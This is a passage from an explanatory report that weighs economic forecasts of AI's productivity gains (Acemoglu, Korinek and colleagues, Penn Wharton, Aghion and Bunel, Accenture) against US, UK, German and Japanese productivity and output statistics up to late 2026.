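| Total TFP gain (%) | 0.66 in 10 years | 6.8 in 10 years | 0.7 in 6 years | 3.1 in 6 years | 13.4 in 6 years |

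Korinek and colleagues convert the productivity gains to logarithms before multiplying, so multiplying their columns directly doesn't give the totals shown. Hulten's theorem is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the changes get larger. But even in the extreme scenario it gives 14.4 percent, compared with 13.4 percent from the full model, so the disagreement is almost entirely about the inputs.

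### Which inputs are out of date?

Acemoglu's estimate of the cost saving is the most outdated part of his forecast. He averaged two experiments, both of which used models older than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports tests of newer models on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It projects a productivity gain of 175 percent and, using Acemoglu's framework, a total gain of about 20 percent over ten years.

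That total is too high. The calculation omits the 23 percent step, which amounts to assuming that firms use AI on every exposed task. It also treats the 175 percent as a cost saving, although no cost can fall by more than 100 percent. A worker who gets 175 percent more done needs 64 percent less time per task. The formula gives about 7 percent with that saving, or 1.7 percent if firms use AI on 23 percent of exposed tasks. Acemoglu also treated a productivity gain as a saving, but the error is small at 27 percent.

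Records of how people use AI suggest even larger gains. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compared Acemoglu's estimate with one based on Anthropic's usage data. In both, AI affects work that accounts for 18 to 20 percent of wages. But people in the experiments behind Acemoglu's estimate worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while the usage data imply 9 to 12 times. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore 0.06 percentage points a year, and the one based on usage data is 0.7 to 1.2 points.

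The usage data probably overstate the gain, since people tend to bring AI the tasks it does well. Korinek and colleagues also discounted such data. For 2026 they assumed gains of 0.30 to 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of what an earlier study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude had found.

Exposure has probably risen too, but use is still low. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of the economy's tasks, and that workers and firms used it for those tasks about a tenth of the time. That comes to 1.4 percent of all the work people did before AI, compared with the 4.6 percent of GDP that Acemoglu expected after ten years. With the assumed gains, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent since 2024. If that is right, AI delivered around half of Acemoglu's ten-year total in about two years, and his forecast will hold only if progress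 slows. But the estimate is rough and relies partly on one company's usage data.

### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu described four ways AI can raise productivity but counted only two: doing workers' tasks and helping workers with them. He left out improvements to processes that machines already run, arguing that generative AI affects different kinds of work. This is a weak reason, because the same underlying technology can also improve robots and fraud detection.

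He also left out new tasks and products because, he wrote, they are hard to measure and the industry is focused on automation and online advertising. He thought better uses of AI might require new institutions and policies. Some new products could also do harm. In a separate calculation, he found that manipulative services could add 2 percent to GDP while making people worse off.

The economist Tyler Cowen objected to the whole method in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He argued that much of the benefit of AI will come from goods that did not exist before, and from better firms displacing the least productive ones. A model that excludes both will produce small estimates of the gains, whatever AI can do. Cowen also noted that Acemoglu offered no empirical evidence that most new AI products would be harmful.

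Cowen is right that Acemoglu's "no more than" 0.66 percent is an upper limit only for the effects he counted. But Cowen did not estimate the effects Acemoglu left out, and some of them would never show up in GDP. Korinek and colleagues point out that the use of AI in the home falls largely outside GDP, however useful people find it.

Science is the largest omission from Acemoglu's estimate. He thought it unlikely that AI would produce large-scale scientific advances that affected the economy within ten years. Cowen replied that if the gains arrive in years 10 to 15, a ten-year estimate is misleading even if it is correct. Economists still disagree about how quickly such gains could come. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes Charles Jones's argument that "weak links", the steps AI can't speed up, will hold back growth even when machines do much of the research.

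Jones also worked on the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, whose model works in a similar way. Research still depends on physical tasks, so even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. Anton Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek, Tom Davidson and others also wrote a 2026 paper in which research does cause growth to explode. Leaving out science therefore looks reasonable up to 2030, but less so for the mid-2030s.

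### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* that Acemoglu still expects AI to raise TFP by about 0.55 percent over the next decade, profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks, and raise GDP by 1 to 1.5 percent. He argues that automation pays off only when machines are much cheaper or better than people, because the cost of fitting them into a business can cancel out a small advantage.

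Acemoglu gave the example of the speech-recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking in a July 2026 essay, available in Chinese as Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). The program was 95 percent accurate in 1997, but consumers gained almost nothing from it over the next two decades. He partly blamed a corporate takeover and compatibility problems.

Some evidence supports his caution. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Danish records showing that using chatbots had little effect on workers' earnings or hours, even though experiments on particular tasks found large gains.

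These are good reasons to expect slow uptake, but they don't justify continuing to use a cost-saving figure from early experiments. Acemoglu accepts that the technology has advanced. In an October 2026 debate, published as *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he called the capabilities of current models impressive and described AI as "potentially very important and transformative".

### Other estimates

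The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, combined Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on the spread of the commercial web and cloud computing. Its study, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), also assumes that AI affects more occupations than Acemoglu did, and more strongly. It projects a total gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055, according to a summary table from an investment firm, Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026). Korinek and colleagues group this study with forecasts of about 1.5 points a year, which seems to be a mistake, since 1.5 percent is the total over a decade.

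The same table lists an estimate of 0.2 to 0.5 points a year from Filippucci, Gal and Schief at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The table is only a rough guide, because it lists Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.2 to 0.4 points when their own main estimate is 0.68.

Aghion and Bunel based a second estimate on two earlier technology booms. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points during Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. They expect a similar rise from AI, but this assumes that AI will matter as much as those technologies did.

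| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Extra growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 10 years | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Acemoglu | GDP | 10 years | 0.09 to 0.16 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Productivity | 2025–2035 | 0.15 |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief (OECD) | Productivity | 15 to 20 years | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Aghion and Bunel, Acemoglu's formula | TFP | 10 years | 0.07 to 1.24 |
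| Aghion and Bunel, historical parallels | Labour productivity | 10 years | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Korinek and colleagues | GDP | 2024–2030 | 0.3, 1.3 or 4.8 |

The averages for Korinek and colleagues don't show that growth accelerates late in the period. Almost all of the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027. By 2030, the economy is growing at 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent a year, depending on the scenario, compared with 2 percent without AI.

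In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they believe an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun. They think 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable expectation for advanced economies. Accenture's 2016 forecast of 4.6 percent growth for the United States in 2035 falls within that range.

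## What do productivity statistics show so far?

Accenture's two best-known forecasts run to 2035 and 2038, so it is too early to say whether either is right, but statistics up to late 2026 allow a partial test. Output per hour in the United States has grown faster since 2019 than it did from 2007 to 2019, but total output has grown at about the rate Accenture expected without AI. In the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, total output has grown more slowly than Accenture expected without AI.

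### What can be tested before 2035

Accenture gave no year-by-year figures for its 2016 forecast, so nobody can check it directly before 2035. Its 2018 projection for 2022 applied only to businesses that matched the top performers' investment, so nobody can use national statistics to test it either.

McKinsey's 2018 simulation projects a net gain of about 1 percent by 2023, and PwC charted its projected gain for every year to 2030. These projections are also hard to check. McKinsey's gain averages only about 0.2 points a year over five years, which would be too small to see when US output per hour fell by 1.5 percent in 2022 and rose by 2.0 percent in 2023. PwC also measured its gains against a baseline it drew up before the pandemic.

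### Productivity in the United States

The main official measure of US productivity is output per hour in nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of GDP. It rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Quarterly growth is much more erratic. The annualized rate was 0.3 percent in the first quarter, 2.1 percent in the second and 3.6 percent in the third, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity up 0.3 percent in first quarter 2026* (2026) and Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

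The longer record below comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), its annual *Total Factor Productivity* release (2026) and the *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* page in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database. The 2025 figure for output per hour includes a later revision reported in *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025* (Ferreira, 2026).

| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) | TFP growth (% a year) |
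|---|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2021 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 2022 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| 2023 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Most of the rise in productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year comes from 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Growth averaged only about 1.5 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, so output per hour must have jumped by more than 5 percent in 2020 to bring the six-year average up to 2.2 percent. Businesses laid off younger and less-educated workers first that year, which raised the average output of those who stayed and left them with more equipment each. TFP, which adjusts for both changes, fell slightly in 2020.

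The figures are more favorable to AI when measured from a later starting point. Output per hour grew by 2.4 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, 0.9 percentage points faster than in 2007–2019, but some of that growth was recovery from the fall in 2022.

Revisions add to the uncertainty. The Bureau first estimated productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8 percent, then cut it to 1.8 percent less than three weeks later. Quartz (2026) reported a cut for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8 to 0.3 percent, while the estimate for the second quarter rose from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. In March 2026, new data on hours worked helped raise the average since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. That increase of 0.2 percentage points is larger than the yearly GDP gain Acemoglu expects from AI.

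TFP gives less reason for optimism, since its growth fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025 while AI use was spreading. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series also adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. TFP rose by 1.1 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026 before this adjustment, but fell by 0.4 percent after it.

Weak TFP matters for Accenture's forecast even though only $897 billion of the US gain in its model comes from TFP. Official statisticians don't treat AI as a separate factor of production, and they count software and data centres as capital. Accenture's augmentation gain, in which existing workers and equipment produce more, would therefore appear mostly as TFP in official figures.

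### Growth compared with Accenture's rates

Accenture forecast total output, so output growth is the fairest comparison. Its forecast for US growth was 2.6 percent a year in the baseline and 4.6 percent with AI. Nonfarm business output grew by 2.6 percent a year between late 2019 and late 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The whole economy grew by around 2.5 percent a year over the three years before May 2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026).

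The other large economies have done worse. Between 2016 and 2025, real GDP grew by a little over 1 percent a year in the United Kingdom and by roughly half a percent in Germany and Japan. Accenture's baseline forecasts were 2.5 percent for the United Kingdom, 1.4 percent for Germany and 0.8 percent for Japan, and with AI it expected 3.9, 3.0 and 2.7 percent. Its 2024 study of Britain lowered the baseline to 1.6 percent, but growth in 2024 and 2025 was still below that.

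These shortfalls don't show that AI has failed, because the pandemic hit all four economies and Germany also lost its supply of cheap Russian gas. They suggest that some of Accenture's baselines were too high. If so, a country could get the full percentage gain from AI and still miss the forecast level of output.

The baseline rates are also for 2035, so they are only a rough guide to earlier years. Purdy and Daugherty equated Italy's gain with 15 percent of its output in 2016, which implies that baseline growth averages roughly 1.2 to 1.3 percent a year up to 2035, compared with their rate of 1.0 percent for 2035 itself.

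### A possible path for the United States

Testing Accenture's forecast of a 35 percent gain for the United States against current data requires an assumption about how the gain builds over time. The formula below, which is not Accenture's, assumes an S-shaped adoption curve with its midpoint in 2031.

level effect in year t = 35% × A(t) / A(2035), where A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(t − 2031)))

The value of s sets how abruptly adoption speeds up. The table uses 0.3 for a gradual curve and 0.5 for a steep one. Both curves reach Accenture's 35 percent in 2035 and give growth close to its 4.6 percent that year. The growth rates include the 2.6 percent baseline.

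| | Gradual curve | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| Level effect in 2023 (%) | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Level effect in 2026 (%) | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| Level effect in 2031 (%) | 23 | 20 |
| Growth in 2026 (%) | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Growth in 2031, the peak (%) | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Growth in 2035 (%) | 4.6 | 4.5 |

Accenture's forecast implies that AI should have made the US economy between 3 and 8 percent larger by 2026, with growth of around 4 percent that year. In the San Francisco Fed's data, business output grew by 2.4 percent in the year to the second quarter. Measured from Accenture's baseline, the gain so far is about zero. To reach the forecast, the economy would have to grow by about 6 percent a year from 2026 to 2035.

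A comparison with the old productivity trend is more favorable to the forecasts. If output per hour had kept growing at 1.5 percent a year after 2019, it would now be about 5 percent lower than it is. This gap is within the range of the two curves, but the comparison counts the whole improvement as an effect of AI, including the jump in 2020.

Growth could start to rise later, but it would then have to rise faster to meet the 2035 forecast. On both curves, growth reaches about 5 percent in 2028. If it is still near 2.5 percent that year, the forecast will be very hard to defend.

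### Why growth figures can mislead

Investment in AI can raise GDP before anyone uses the AI, because statisticians count a data centre as output while it is under construction, whether or not it later raises productivity. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimated that spending on data centres and related equipment accounted for roughly 90 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The estimate doesn't imply that growth would have been close to zero without this spending, because some of the money and workers would have gone into other projects, and the United States imports much of the equipment, which reduces the net contribution to GDP.

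Once a data centre is running, it adds to capital per worker and can raise output per hour without any unusual improvement in efficiency. Economists at the San Francisco Fed think this may explain why output per hour has grown faster than TFP since 2022.

The gains may also come late. Companies invested heavily in computers between the 1970s and the 1990s with little visible improvement in efficiency, and Fortune (2026) describes that period as a lag before the later boom. The lag is partly an effect of accounting, because when staff spend a month redesigning how they work, statisticians count their hours as an input but usually don't count the new know-how as output. Measured productivity therefore dips first and rises later, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. When they adjusted for this uncounted investment tied to computers and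 software, US TFP in 2017 was about 16 percent higher than the official figure.

Economists at the San Francisco Fed looked for signs of a similar turning point now. Their statistical model sorts the past into periods of high and low productivity growth and estimates which kind the economy is in. Using data up to the end of 2025, it gives a 57 percent probability of a high-growth period based on output per hour, but only 21 percent based on TFP. They then ran the model on data ending in 1997, when the computer boom had already begun. Both probabilities were rising but still well short of certainty, and the one based on output per hour was again higher.

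The parallel is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of two or three weak years. But it rests on only one earlier boom, and the model detects faster growth without identifying its cause.

Errors in counting hours can also look like changes in productivity. If surveys miss some of the hours immigrants work but GDP still includes the goods they produce, measured output per hour will be too high.

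### Studies of AI's own contribution

Researchers try to avoid these problems by surveying managers directly, but the results differ. *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on either productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. The two curves above show a gain of 5 to 6 percent between 2025 and 2028.

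A survey of nearly 750 executives by the Atlanta Fed in March 2026 was more positive. According to the bank BMO, more than half of the firms had invested in AI, and the effects were generally positive, with the largest gains in finance, professional services and other high-skill sectors. Most of the gains came from efficiency and innovation rather than extra equipment. But the survey measured efficiency by revenue, and a firm can raise its revenue by taking customers from a rival, which adds much less to the economy as a whole.

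In a 2025 study for the St. Louis Fed, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming used a national survey that asked workers how much time they had saved with generative AI in the previous week. The savings came to 1.6 percent of all hours worked, including the hours of people who didn't use it. They estimated that this could have raised US labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent since the release of ChatGPT. Productivity growth had also sped up more in industries where workers reported larger savings, which supports the estimate, although other differences between the industries could explain the pattern.

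The 1.3 percent result is compatible with the steep curve, on which AI adds 1.4 percent between 2022 and 2025, but well below the 3.5 percent on the gradual curve. However, it is an upper estimate, because it relies on people's own judgement of how much time they saved and assumes that they used that time to produce more.

The clearest positive result comes from company accounts. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues (2026), at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank, studied more than 12,000 European firms. Productive firms tend to adopt AI first, so simply comparing users with non-users would exaggerate its effect. To reduce this bias, the researchers predicted each firm's adoption from that of similar firms in the United States. They found that AI raised labour productivity by about 4 percent on average, with no sign of job losses. This is a substantial gain for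 a technology at an early stage, but the economy would be only about 4 percent more productive even if every firm achieved it.

### Accenture's own findings in Britain

Accenture's *Widespread AI Adoption in the UK Has Yet to Scale* (April 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about results so far. Accenture surveyed 1,891 employees with the polling firm YouGov, and 510 business leaders in the UK and Ireland. Nearly one in five workers used generative AI every day, three times the share in 2024. But only one in ten organisations had scaled AI up or built it into their core operations, and 46 percent of executives said AI had so far had little impact on profit and loss.

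More than a quarter of the executives thought switching AI off would make little immediate difference to how their organisation ran. Only about a quarter of employees said their team had restructured a major process around AI. Accenture acknowledges that the gains are "not yet visible in productivity data", and compares this with earlier technologies that improved faster than companies could reorganise.

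Accenture's explanation fits the surveys of executives, but the evidence for its recommended solution is weaker. It found that organisations acting on all five of its priorities, which include redesigning work and connecting data systems, were more than four times as likely to scale AI successfully as those acting on one. However, it defined success partly by whether AI was embedded in operations, which is close to what some of the priorities describe. Better-run companies may also be more likely both to act on the priorities and to scale AI successfully.

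The delay already matters for public finances, because Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility now includes productivity gains from AI in its fiscal forecasts. Accenture has raised its estimate of the share of British working hours exposed to AI from 47 to 82 percent, but this doesn't measure how many of those hours firms have changed. In a model that multiplies exposure by uptake and the gain per task, the higher estimate would raise the projected benefit by about three-quarters, even if no company had produced more.
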